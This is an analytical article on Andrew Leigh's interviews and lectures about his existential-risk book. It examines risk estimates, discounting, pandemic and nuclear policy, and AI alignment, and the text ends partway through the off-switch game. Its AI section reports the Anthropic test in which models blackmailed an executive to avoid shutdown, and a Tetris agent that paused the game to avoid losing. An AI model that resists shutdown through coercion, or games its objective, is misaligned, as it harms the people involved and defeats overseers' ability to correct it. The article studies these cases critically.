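# Andrew Leigh's interviews and talks on "What's the Worst That Could Happen?"

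## The book, the speaker and the record of his appearances

Andrew Leigh is an Australian economist and politician. He has been a Labor member of the federal House of Representatives since 2010, representing the Canberra seat of Fenner, and was previously a professor of economics at the Australian National University (ANU). He holds arts and law degrees from the University of Sydney and a doctorate in public policy from Harvard. In November 2021 MIT Press published his book *What's the Worst That Could Happen? Existential Risk and Extreme Politics*, which surveys the dangers that could end human history and the kind of politics that makes them harder to handle.

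Labor was in opposition when the book appeared, and Leigh was its Shadow Assistant Minister for Treasury and Charities. After Labor won the May 2022 election, he became an assistant minister. The Lowy Institute's short biography, *Andrew Leigh*, lists his responsibilities as competition, charities and Treasury. He has continued to speak about the book's subject while in government. On 21 May 2026 he gave a lecture at the University of Tasmania called "The Economics of Human Extinction", and the Australian Treasury's *Interview with Ryk Goddard, Hobart Breakfast, ABC Radio* (2026) is the official transcript of a radio interview from the same day. But he did most of his public speaking about the book in the six months or so after publication, in at least nine interviews, broadcasts and public conversations.

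Leigh argues in the book that humanity faces a much larger chance of catastrophe in the coming century than most people assume, and that politicians neglect this danger because they are occupied with the details of legislation and regulation. He says populist movements worsen the neglect because they depend on their followers' immediate grievances. He also considers populism itself a danger because it weakens democratic institutions. The Australian National University's *In conversation with Andrew Leigh*, the announcement of one of his talks, summarises this argument and lists the main threats he covers: pandemics, climate change, nuclear arms and runaway superintelligence. The Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia's *What's the worst that could happen?* adds bioterrorism and compares the book to a mixture of disaster and science fiction films, including *Dr Strangelove* and *The Matrix*.

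Most books on human extinction are by philosophers and scientists. Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, began his 2022 review in Australian Book Review, *Meeting the challenge of Global Extinction*, by remarking that most people, and certainly most politicians, spend little time thinking about whether human life will still exist in a hundred years.

### What the terms mean

In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll for the podcast *Mindscape*, Leigh defined existential risks as things that would "either end humanity or fundamentally alter the trajectory of the human project". He often uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the same thing.

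The definition has two halves, and Carroll asked about the difference between them, since a disaster can cause terrible disruption without preventing future generations from existing. Leigh agreed that it matters whether future generations never exist or whether they live worse lives, or humanity needs a couple of centuries to get back on track. He hesitated longest over climate change, but the work of Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist who studied the small chance of extreme warming, eventually persuaded him to include it. He left out solar flares. Carroll suggested that a large flare could destroy the world's electrical grid and kill millions, and pointed out that our ancestors' survival is little comfort because they had no grid to lose. Leigh replied that it was still hard to see how this would wipe out humanity, and classed it as "bad but not catastrophic". He was applying only the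 first half of his definition, extinction, and not the looser second half.

In his Lowy Institute essay *What's the worst that could happen?*, Leigh defined populism as the view that politics is a conflict between a pure mass of people and a vile elite. Politicians on the left or the right can hold that view, though Leigh wrote that most populist leaders in office are on the right.

A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds human ability across most tasks. Unaligned AI is an AI system whose goals differ from what people want. A very capable machine might still serve human purposes well, and a weak one might do little harm even if it pursued the wrong goal. Leigh worries about the combination, which he described in the Lowy Institute essay as a machine "smarter than us" that "doesn't share our goals".

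Leigh listed much the same threats from one appearance to the next but ordered them differently, so no single answer is good evidence of a settled ranking. When Carroll asked for his top three, Leigh named nuclear war, bioterrorism and AI. The Canberra Times, which interviewed him in December 2021, reported that he put pandemics, extreme weather and AI first. A few weeks before that interview, he had named climate change as the most obvious threat.

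### From peace marches to extinction

The first danger of this kind that Leigh remembers is nuclear war. He told Carroll that in the 1980s, in "grade four or something", he and a schoolmate agreed that they would never finish high school because a nuclear catastrophe would destroy the world first. As a teenager he joined the Palm Sunday anti-nuclear rallies, and as an adult he argued for action on climate change.

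None of this amounted to a concern with extinction in general. Leigh wrote in the Lowy Institute essay that when he entered parliament in 2010, his priority was "people's quality of life, not the end of life itself". He told Carroll that climate change was on his radar then, but unchecked artificial intelligence was not.

He has explained the change in two ways. He told Carroll that he began to think in probabilities about what could end the human project, and he cited the estimate by Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, that the chance of this happening within a century is one in six. He has also credited the COVID-19 pandemic. The magazine Global Geneva quoted him as saying on another podcast that, ironically, it took a global pandemic to make him think about the long term. The explanations are compatible. Ord's book on the subject, *The Precipice*, came out in March 2020, when countries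 were closing their borders because of the pandemic, though it is unclear from Leigh's remarks which influenced him first.

Carroll asked whether Leigh's colleagues in parliament rolled their eyes at the subject. Leigh answered that interest in particular dangers had come and gone. Nuclear war was vivid in the 1980s, and in recent years politicians had come to take pandemics and climate change more seriously. But he said the political establishment had not taken up the idea of catastrophic risk as a whole.

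Galina Limorenko, a doctoral candidate in neuroscience at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, interviewed Leigh for the podcast that Global Geneva drew on. She asked him how politics differs from academic life. He replied that politics is "much more of a team sport". He said it tests persuasive skill more than economics does, depends more on long-term relationships, and places less value on "cute, quirky or unusual ideas". He gave the treatment of mistakes as an example. In an economics seminar, he said, the kindest thing to do for a colleague is to point out the fatal flaw in their work and explain how to fix it, but doing the same in a political meeting does not always get as warm a response.

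By those standards, preventing extinction is an awkward cause for a politician to adopt. The idea is unusual, and it needs the support of colleagues who, Leigh estimated to Limorenko, spend "a remarkably low amount of time" on the long term. He still has the academic habit of writing, and has produced a book every year or two since he entered politics. When Limorenko asked whether he would recommend a political career to young people, he said "absolutely" and called it the most diverse and interesting work he had ever done.

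### Nine appearances and what survives of them

Leigh keeps many of his recordings on his own podcast, *Andrew Leigh MP*. The dates there and the hosts' notices give a fairly complete chronology.

| Date | Host | Format | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 November 2021 | Galina Limorenko, New Books Network | Podcast, 42 minutes | Audio; quotations in Global Geneva |
| December 2021 | The Canberra Times | Newspaper interview | News report with quotations |
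| Probably 13 December 2021 | Brian Schmidt, astronomer and then ANU vice-chancellor | Public conversation, about an hour | Audio |
| 21 December 2021 | Steve Austin, ABC Brisbane | Radio interview, 12 minutes | Audio |
| 17 January 2022 | Julian Huppert, with Jesus College, Cambridge, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Online talk | Audio |
| 7 March 2022 (release) | Sean Carroll, *Mindscape*, episode 187 | Podcast, 1 hour 20 minutes | Audio and full transcript |
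| April or May 2022 (podcast upload) | Robyn Williams, *The Science Show* | Radio interview | Audio |
| 29 April 2022 (podcast release) | Mark Rubbo of the Melbourne bookseller Readings | Conversation, 35 minutes | Audio |
| Unknown | Luke Kemp, for the Commission for the Human Future | Public discussion | Announcement |

Some of these dates are inferred. The Canberra Times said the Schmidt event would take place on "Monday evening", and Leigh (2021) posted the recording, *What's the Worst That Could Happen*, on Thursday 16 December, so the event was most likely on Monday the 13th. The newspaper also said the book would come out "later this week", although MIT Press had published it a month earlier. It may have meant the book's arrival in Australian shops.

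The order of episodes on Leigh's podcast shows roughly when he uploaded his *Science Show* interview with Williams. The interview comes directly after a lecture that he posted as number 98 on 7 April 2022, according to the listing on the podcast app Metacast. Number 100 followed on 27 May, so he uploaded the interview between those two dates, but the original broadcast could have been earlier. In number 100, Leigh interviewed the AI researcher Toby Walsh about Walsh's book on the morality of AI.

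AustLit's *Andrew Leigh in Conversation* (2022), a library record, gives the date and length of the Rubbo podcast. The podcast is presumably a recording of the Zoom event advertised in Readings' *Andrew Leigh in conversation with Mark Rubbo*, whose date is unclear. The discussion with Kemp, a researcher on the collapse of civilisations, is the least documented of the nine. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Andrew Leigh in Conversation with the Commission for the Human Future* gives no date, and no recording or transcript has turned up. The organisers introduced Leigh by his opposition title and referred to the book's release in the past tense, which suggests the discussion took place between November 2021 and the May 2022 election.

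Jesus College, Cambridge's *What's the worst that could happen?* (2022) lists the event as an hour and a half long, but the version on Leigh's podcast, *Discussing 'What's the Worst That Could Happen?' at Cambridge University* (2022), runs for only eleven minutes. The recording the college linked to in a note after the event is a better place to look for the whole discussion.

Only the Carroll interview has a full transcript from its host. Journalists wrote up two others, the Limorenko interview in Global Geneva and one in The Canberra Times. Five exist only as audio, and their announcements confirm that Leigh spoke about the book but don't include what he said.

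The press reports need some care because they mix the reporters' own words with Leigh's. Global Geneva, for example, opened its article by calling populism the biggest threat, outside quotation marks. Leigh told Carroll that the most worrying catastrophic risk, on his estimate, was unchecked artificial intelligence, and he usually presents populism as something that aggravates the other dangers. The Carroll transcript contains plain mishearings, such as "out of line artificial intelligence" where Leigh must have said "unaligned", and "the general Science" for the journal *Science*. These rarely obscure the sense, but they are a reason not to rely on a single odd word.

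### Why Carroll made an exception

Carroll does not normally interview working politicians or candidates for office. He said at the start of the episode that he considers politics important but separate from understanding the world, which is the purpose of his podcast. He does not want guests who have come to push a policy proposal or a candidacy.

Carroll let Leigh on the show because of his academic background and because he judged the book a serious intellectual work. "Most politicians' books are not published by MIT Press," he said. Carroll had already discussed existential risk with the astronomer Martin Rees and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and he also wanted to hear what governments and ordinary people could do about it. He told listeners that the policy proposals ended up interesting him less than the change of outlook Leigh was asking for.

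Carroll questioned Leigh much as he would a fellow academic, asking where the one in six figure comes from, whether economists are right to count future lives for less than present ones, and why nobody could simply unplug a dangerous machine. Leigh had to give reasons for his conclusions, so the interview is a better source for his reasoning than the two press reports together.

Carroll and Leigh recorded the *Mindscape* episode, *Andrew Leigh on the Politics of Looming Disasters*, some seven weeks before its release. Carroll mentioned that a large volcano had erupted in the Pacific "a couple days" before they spoke, almost certainly the eruption near Tonga on 15 January 2022, which places the recording in the same week as the Cambridge talk. They talked at some length about nuclear accidents and missiles on hair-trigger alert but did not mention Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which began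 on 24 February, between the recording and the release.

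## A one in six chance and the case for insurance

In his talks about the book, Leigh mainly argued that governments should pay to reduce the risk of humanity coming to an end, much as households buy fire insurance. He put that risk at roughly one in six within a century. He also argued that reducing it costs little, and that the people who would never live if humanity ended matter as much as people alive today.

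### Where one in six comes from

The one in six figure is Toby Ord's. In *The Precipice*, he estimated the chance that each of several dangers would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen man-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other man-made risks | 1 in 50 |
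| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All dangers together | 1 in 6 |

When Carroll asked where one in six came from, Leigh listed natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and AI, and said they added up to about that figure. But Ord's estimates for those risks add up to about 13 per cent, or between one in seven and one in eight. Most of the difference comes from the "unforeseen" and "other" risks, which Leigh did not mention. He also said he would add authoritarian rule backed by surveillance technology to Ord's list, though MichaelA points out in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* that the "other" entry already covers dystopian scenarios, along with nanotechnology and extreme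 scientific experiments.

Gareth Evans complained in his Australian Book Review article that neither Leigh nor Ord had explained the method well enough. He called the individual figures "knowledgeable guesstimates" and said the arithmetic behind the total was not obvious. The figures add up to 19 per cent. If the dangers are independent, the right way to combine them is to multiply the chances of surviving each one, which leaves an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe, close to Ord's one in six. The figures themselves are harder to defend than the arithmetic, and the total depends heavily on the one for AI. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were one in 100 instead of one in ten, the total would fall to about one in ten.

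Carroll pressed Leigh on the same weakness, saying he would have given very different odds of nuclear war in 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000, and asking how anyone could be confident in such numbers. Leigh conceded that they were "heavily back of the envelope". He explained that the estimate multiplies the chance that nuclear weapons are launched by the chance that a launch leads to global catastrophe, and that nobody has a good sense of either. The aim was a rough order of magnitude, and "the point is it's bigger than you'd think". Carroll took this to mean something like one in ten rather than one in 100,000, and Leigh agreed.

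This is a more modest claim than one in six, but experts disagree even on the order of magnitude. The blogger titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction within five years ranged from one in 100 billion to one in ten. Leigh has said that expert surveys produce figures similar to Ord's. That is true of at least one survey, in which participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk gave a median estimate of 19 per cent for extinction by 2100. However, people who attend such a conference are probably more worried than most.

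In his Lowy Institute essay, Leigh also used Ord's number more narrowly than Ord did, calling it the chance of a "species-ending event". Ord's total includes disasters that leave survivors, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia, so his estimate for extinction alone must be lower. But Ord also assumed that humanity would make a serious effort to reduce the risks, and he thought the total risk would be about twice as high if it did not.

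Leigh then extended the figure to a millennium, comparing humanity to someone who plays Russian roulette once a century and has a five in six chance of losing within that time. The chance of surviving ten rounds is (5/6)^10, or about 16 per cent, so the chance of losing is about 84 per cent, which matches Leigh's figure. This assumes the risk stays at one in six every century, a condition he stated to Carroll. If the risk fell to one in 100 after the first century, the chance of losing within the millennium would be about 24 per cent.

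### Climate, war, disease and the sun

Leigh included climate change because of Martin Weitzman's estimates. He told Carroll these were perhaps a one in ten chance of six degrees of warming and a one in 100 chance of ten degrees. At ten degrees, he expected global famine, more violence, the loss of coastal cities and unprecedented weather disasters. He added that Venus once had an atmosphere not very different from Earth's and now has a surface temperature of 460 degrees.

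Carroll objected that ten degrees is a long way from a few hundred, and asked what could take the Earth that far. Leigh gave the example of Venus, where evaporating water formed a blanket of steam that trapped more heat, the vapour broke up into hydrogen and oxygen, and the solar wind swept the hydrogen away. But he added that this happened three and a half billion years ago and took about ten million years. Carroll rightly replied that this was a "millions of years kind of thing", so the example doesn't support an estimate for the next century.

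Weitzman's odds of extreme warming also look less plausible than they did when Leigh wrote the book. In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that emissions were heading for the lower half of the range that climate scientists had considered. Scientists had also become more certain how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had previously put the likely range at 1.5 to 4.5 degrees, with about a one in six chance of more. It now gives 2.5 to 4 degrees, with a 95 per cent chance that the figure is below 5. Ord concluded that the existential risk from climate change had fallen. Leigh told Limorenko, in remarks that Global Geneva reported, that even modest cuts in emissions greatly reduce the chance of a really awful outcome. That remains a good reason to cut emissions, even without a comparison to Venus.

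Ord thought nuclear risk had gone up, mainly because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. But he said no known scientific pathway leads from an all-out war with current arsenals to human extinction, which is why his estimate for nuclear war is so low. Leigh still named nuclear war first when Carroll asked for his top three risks.

Leigh told Carroll the odds were one in 30 that bioterrorism "knocks out the world's population". Ord's one in 30 is for engineered pandemics of every origin, including laboratory accidents and weapons made by governments. The record of terrorism alone is much less alarming. In his Giblin Lecture at the University of Tasmania, published by the Australian Treasury as *The economics of human extinction* (2026), Leigh cited a count of 33 biological attacks by terrorists between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people. He argues that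 the attackers lacked the ability, not the will, and that new technology may give terrorists that ability. This is plausible, but it means the estimate rests on a forecast about technology, not on past attacks.

The past is a good guide to the chance of extinction only for natural disasters. Humans have survived for about 200,000 years, so natural events that could kill everyone must be rare. The encyclopedia article *Global catastrophic risk* reports a formal version of this argument, which puts the natural risk of extinction below one in 14,000 a year, or about 0.7 per cent a century. Leigh used the same reasoning to set solar flares aside.

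Carroll's reply about the electrical grid shows the limits of this argument. A flare with a 1 per cent chance each year could have struck many times before people had electricity, and nobody would have known. Ord accepts a similar limit for natural pandemics, because air travel and other changes affect how disease spreads. As *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* notes, he also accepts that past survival is better evidence about extinction than about a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Leigh is probably right that a flare would not kill everyone, but his argument does not rule out such a collapse.

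### What a future person is worth

Economists usually give a benefit less value the later it arrives, which they call discounting. Carroll asked whether a cost-benefit analysis of extinction should do the same, and Leigh said that discounting leads to absurd results when applied to lives. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, he said, one life today is worth more than eight billion lives in 500 years, and by the same reasoning Christopher Columbus's life is worth more than the lives of everybody now alive.

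The calculation is correct. Over 500 years, a 5 per cent rate reduces the value of a life by a factor of 1.05^500, or about 39 billion. But the example depends on a high rate. In the Giblin Lecture, Leigh gave the usual range as 3 to 5 per cent, and at 3 per cent the factor is 2.6 million. Columbus's life would then no longer outweigh the lives of everyone alive today, but it would still equal 2.6 million of them, which few people would accept. Leigh said in the lecture that discounting makes sense for income and consumption, but less sense for the survival of future generations.

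Leigh told Carroll that valuing ourselves above future people is "presentism", a word he credited to the philosopher William MacAskill. He described it as a form of prejudice comparable to racism and sexism. Carroll was sympathetic but pointed out how little we know about helping people in the distant future, since someone might easily fix today's problem in ten years. Leigh accepted this as a reason to act differently, but not to value those people less.

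Combining this argument with the Russian roulette comparison creates a more serious difficulty. Leigh speaks of trillions of future lives, and his Lowy Institute essay mentions another 30 million generations. The philosopher David Thorstad shows in *High risk, low reward* that a constant high risk makes such a future almost impossible. If the chance of extinction each century is r, humanity can expect to survive another (1 − r)/r centuries on average. At one in six, that is five centuries. Removing all of this century's risk would then be worth one extra century of human life, which is a great deal but far less than trillions of lives.

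The very long future matters only if the danger is high now and then falls to a very low level. Thorstad calls this the "time of perils" hypothesis and thinks the evidence for it is weak. Leigh does not need to be sure of it, since even a small chance of a very long future could matter a lot. But if he assumes a constant risk when he calculates the odds and a falling risk when he counts the lives, he needs to give a reason to expect the fall.

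Carroll was also uneasy about multiplying tiny risks by billions of people, and asked for a reason that did not depend on utilitarianism. Leigh suggested thinking of future people as descendants. Someone who loves their children will love their grandchildren, he said, and has no reason not to love great-great-grandchildren they will never meet. He admitted that this might appeal less to people without children. The argument is also weak for anyone who doubts that we have a duty to bring people into existence, because a parent can want any descendants they have to live good lives without thinking that there must be descendants for thousands of years.

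### Counting only people alive today

Leigh had a better answer by 2026. In the Giblin Lecture he set out the philosopher Derek Parfit's distinction between two views. On the total view, an extra happy life makes the world better. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for somebody, so people who never exist lose nothing. Leigh said he found it hard to believe that additional good lives have no value. But he argued that his case does not depend on their value, because extinction would kill everyone now alive.

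His main evidence was the work of Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million that American government agencies are willing to spend to save one life. At that price, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American GDP per head. Jones then works out how much a selfish person would spend each year to reduce the risk from AI, given that the spending may not work very well.

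In his main example there is a 1 per cent chance of extinction in about ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The remaining life of an average American, after ten years and some discounting, is worth about 120 years of consumption. A rough version of Jones's formula gives

0.5 × 1% × 120 − 1/(0.5 × 10) = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4,

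or 40 per cent of GDP a year. The shortcut is accurate only for small amounts of spending, and the exact answer is 15.8 per cent. Adding future people equal in number to the present population raises it to 29.5 per cent.

Jones does not know the true values, so he ran ten million simulations with different ones. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs. In 33 per cent of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did too little to reduce it. Leigh told his audience that the best level was above 8 per cent in Jones's "baseline selfish calibration", but that figure is the average across the simulations. He did not mention the runs in which the best level was zero.

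Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, whom Leigh also cited, reach a similar result in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of its consumption every year to remove even a 1 per cent risk from AI. Both papers support Leigh's claim that ordinary economics can justify large spending. They assume that the risk is as high as 1 per cent and do not prove it.

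In *Weakness of economics of extinction*, a July 2026 response to the lecture, the columnist Crispin Hull argued that cost-benefit analysis cannot deal with extinction because the loss is in theory infinite. Avoiding it would then justify an infinite price, which no government would consider paying. Hull attributed this view to Leigh, but Leigh had said almost the opposite, that giving up cost-benefit analysis would remove a disciplined way to measure the loss. Jones's calculation also shows that the loss is finite if one counts only people alive today.

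Hull makes a stronger point when he writes that people install solar panels when it saves them money, but far too few will do it to prevent extinction. Leigh agrees about the incentives. He said in the lecture that unborn people cannot vote or pay for their own protection, and that each country can hope others will bear the cost. Jones calculates what a society should spend if it acts as one, but his calculation gives no single government or company a reason to go first.

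### What the insurance would buy

Leigh told The Canberra Times that none of these disasters is probable, but that they deserve "a little bit more energy" for the same reason that people insure their homes. According to Global Geneva, he thinks politicians spend their time on problems comparable to losing a mobile phone and neglect those comparable to a house burning down.

The odds fit the comparison with fire insurance fairly well. Leigh puts the chance of a house fire at about one in 300 a year, and Ord's one in six, spread evenly over a century, is about one in 550 a year. The comparison fails in another respect. Fire insurance pays the owner after a fire rather than preventing it, and the money comes from people whose houses didn't burn. Nobody would be left to compensate humanity. Leigh is proposing something more like smoke alarms and a fire brigade, and their value depends on how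 much they reduce the risk.

The cheapest measures he discusses concern disease. He told Carroll that the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, has a monitoring budget smaller than that of a typical McDonald's restaurant. Ord makes the same comparison in *The Precipice* and puts the convention's whole budget at $1.4 million a year. The convention has never had an inspection system, so "monitoring" overstates what it does. Leigh also wanted much more money for ProMED, a service that collects doctors' reports of unusual outbreaks and helped to detect COVID-19 early. He said its global budget was $1 million a year, about the cost of a suburban playground.

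Multiplying those budgets several times over would cost a national government almost nothing by its own standards, and far less than the 1 per cent of GDP that Jones's model usually supports spending, which for the United States is nearly $300 billion a year. Leigh has shown that some useful precautions are cheap, but not that cheap precautions would remove much of the one in six risk. He also did not tell Carroll what it would cost to make AI safe, and AI is the largest risk in Ord's total.

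Leigh also supported a proposal by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to screen DNA for dangerous sequences. Companies that make DNA would check each order, and laboratory machines that print DNA would have the same check built in. Leigh wanted better security at high-risk laboratories and limits on publishing research that makes diseases more dangerous, since a paper refused by one journal can appear in another. When Carroll asked whether any of this was before parliament, Leigh said these were still policy proposals. More than four years later, in the Giblin Lecture, he was still calling for DNA screening, tighter laboratory practices and better disease surveillance. Ord said in 2024 that the kind of research Leigh wanted to restrict was continuing much as it had before the pandemic.

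Leigh wanted governments to take nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert, which keeps them ready to launch within minutes, and to build in a way of calling them back. He also argued for smaller arsenals and a promise by every nuclear power not to strike first. In support, he cited the Cuban missile crisis, when a Soviet submarine facing depth charges almost fired a nuclear weapon by mistake. But he was wrong to tell Carroll that "tens of thousands" of weapons were on hair-trigger alert. In early 2022 the world had fewer than 13,000 nuclear warheads, and only about 2,000 were on high alert.

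An accidental launch would still do harm even with the smaller number, and events have gone against what Leigh proposed. The United States and Russia still keep missiles ready for rapid launch. Ord said in 2024 that their last major arms treaty, New START, would expire in February 2026 and could not be renewed again, and he thought stockpiles would most likely grow. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45 per cent of the funding for work on nuclear arms reduction, had also withdrawn from the field.

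## What he said about artificial intelligence

Leigh gave AI more prominence among the dangers he discussed as he continued promoting the book. In November 2021, he listed for Limorenko climate change, pandemics, nuclear war and "even the risk of runaway artificial intelligence", as Global Geneva quoted him. By December, AI was among the three dangers he put first for The Canberra Times. In January 2022, he told Carroll that AI worried him most, although many people still regarded it as science fiction.

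His opinion may not have changed much in those two months. The book was already in print, and Ord, whose figures he relied on, attributes more than half of the total risk to AI. Leigh's use of "even" suggests he expected Limorenko's listeners to find the idea far-fetched.

### Overtaking people and pulling ahead

Leigh told Carroll that researchers disagree about when machines will exceed human ability, but that the median guess in "one recent survey" was 2061 and almost nobody in the field thinks it impossible. Once machines surpass us, he said, they will presumably pull far ahead, and we can't assume they will share our values.

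He didn't name the survey, but it was probably the one that Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasts, and her colleagues ran in 2016 and published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Its list of tasks includes two that Leigh mentioned, writing a bestseller and driving a truck. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a later survey paper, Grace's team received 352 responses, and the median respondent saw an even chance of human-level machine intelligence within 45 years, or by 2061. The team defined such intelligence as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

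The 2061 date depends heavily on how the question was worded. Grace's team also asked when machines would outperform people at all jobs, which should amount to the same thing, and the median forecast was about 2136. Leigh did report a typical answer to the more usual question. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which describes a 2019 survey, put the even chance at 2060.

Leigh used board games to show how far machines might pull ahead. He said a chess computer now beats a human 99 per cent of the time and a Go computer 99.99995 per cent of the time, and he compared playing one to boxing the world heavyweight champion. The Go figure, one loss in two million games, presumably comes from a rating formula, because nobody has played enough games to measure it. It also applies only to ordinary play. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a top Go program by exploiting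 a weakness that another program had found.

The games show that machines need not stop at the human level. They are poor evidence of how quickly AI would improve in other areas, because Go has fixed rules and an exact score, and a program can practise against itself millions of times. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The experts expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI in less than 30 years, which is compatible with Leigh's conclusion but also with a fairly slow transition.

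Leigh thought a superintelligence's values were more likely to be "orthogonal" (unrelated) to human values than hostile to them. Bostrom, who co-wrote that survey, argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so greater ability does not by itself make a machine kinder. Leigh had also spoken to Limorenko about an AI that gives humans the moral standing of pets. That is milder than extinction, but while most owners are fond of their pets, they decide where the animals live and whether they breed.

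### Paperclips and King Midas

When Carroll asked what such a machine would do to harm us, Leigh answered, "Short answer is, we don't know." He then gave three examples. In Bostrom's well-known example, a supercomputer tries to make as many paperclips as possible and uses our buildings and cars as raw material. A machine instructed to maximise human happiness puts our brains in vats and feeds them drugs. A machine looking for a cure for cancer gives more people cancer.

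Leigh called this "perverse instantiation", or the King Midas problem, after the king who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. The machine achieves its stated goal in a way its makers never wanted. The cancer example is muddled in the transcript, where the machine raises the cancer rate to improve detection. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives a clearer version in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), in which the machine induces tumours in everyone because running medical trials on the whole population is the fastest way to find a cure.

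A machine clever enough to do these things would probably know that nobody wanted them, and current language models already interpret ordinary requests sensibly. But a machine can understand what people meant and still pursue something else if that is what its training rewarded. The stories are therefore misleading about where the difficulty lies. Developers have to make sure that training produces the goals they intended, and careful wording will not do that.

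In his 2026 Giblin Lecture, which the Australian Treasury published, Leigh called the problem of aligning AI "deeper than poor prompting or buggy code". He also drew on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who points out that an AI could be aligned with a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values, and that these can conflict. For example, a machine that follows its user's instructions exactly may still damage the user's interests.

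### Whether anyone could unplug it

Carroll thought AI was progressing towards human-like general intelligence more slowly than Leigh supposed, and that general intelligence was very different from skill at chess or Go. But he added that this might not matter, because people could get into trouble by handing power to algorithms that were nothing like a human mind.

He then asked why we couldn't just unplug the computer, which he called his dumbest, most naive question. Leigh replied that a machine smarter than us would want to improve itself, acquire resources and resist being shut down. Leigh gave the example of an AI agent that was supposed to maximise its score in Tetris. Nobody can win Tetris, because the falling blocks eventually reach the top, so the agent paused the game just before it lost. Leigh said this meant that we had already seen resistance to shutdown "in the lab to some extent".

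The program is almost certainly the one Murphy (2013) describes in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*. Tom Murphy, a programmer, presented it on April Fools' Day at SIGBOVIK (2013), a joke conference at Carnegie Mellon University, but the program was real. Murphy's summary of a later talk explains that one program watches a person play a Nintendo game and works out what "winning" is, and a second searches for the button presses that win the most. The first program does this by looking for numbers in the console's memory that tend to go up. In Tetris, the software stacked the blocks badly and pressed pause when every other button led to a loss.

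This is a good example of a program meeting its goal in a way nobody intended, but it is weak evidence of resistance to shutdown. Although the program kept the game from ending, it had no representation of itself or of the computer it ran on, and Murphy could have switched it off at any time.

Carroll liked the example but drew a different lesson from it. He could imagine an AI that was better than him at writing symphonies and fiction but had no instinct for self-preservation. Intelligence and self-preservation go together in animals because both evolved, he said, and a designed machine doesn't have to have both. Leigh doubted this because he thought almost any desire would "effectively encode a desire not to be turned off", since a machine that is off can't achieve anything. He compared this with the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which require a robot to avoid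 injuring humans, to obey orders and to protect itself. Some people think the third law is unnecessary because it follows from the other two.

Leigh's reasoning is sound for a machine that pursues a goal over a long period and can foresee being switched off. It doesn't apply to a capable system that answers a question and stops, because the system then has no remaining goal that switching it off would interfere with.

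In a comment under the episode, one listener rejected the whole argument, writing that chess computers don't care whether they win and that no computer has goals, desires or awareness. The listener thought the real danger was people using computers for selfish or harmful purposes, such as collecting data or building lethal drones. Leigh had made this objection easier by talking about what machines "want", but the danger he describes doesn't require feelings. Murphy's program had none, and it still found the pause button. Another listener mentioned the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight software repeatedly pushed the nose down against the pilots' efforts in two crashes that killed 346 people. That software had no desires either, and it was far simpler than anything people now call AI.

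In the Giblin Lecture, Leigh replaced the Tetris example with an experiment the AI company Anthropic published in 2025. Anthropic had a model handle a company's email. The model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down later that day. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Most of the other leading models Anthropic tested also blackmailed the executive most of the time.

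Nobody had told the models to protect themselves, so this is much closer to what Leigh had claimed in 2022. The result still calls for caution, because Anthropic deliberately wrote the scenario to leave the model few other ways of avoiding the shutdown. The models may also have been imitating the many human stories about threatened machines, rather than working out that survival would serve their goals. If so, the result is weaker evidence for the theory, though the executive would be harmed either way.

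### Observant, humble and altruistic

Leigh told Carroll that we should build computers that are observant, humble and altruistic. They would watch us, act in our interests, and recognise that human society is complicated and that they have more to learn about it. He said the advantage is that nobody has to lock in a particular moral code.

He did not say where the idea came from, but it closely follows Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*. Russell proposes that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from human behaviour.

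The uncertainty gives the machine a reason to accept being switched off. Russell and three colleagues worked this out in a 2016 paper, *The Off-Switch Game*. Suppose a machine is considering an action that has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of costing the owner 10. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits and lets the owner decide, the owner will allow the action when it is good and press the switch when it is bad, which gives

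0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

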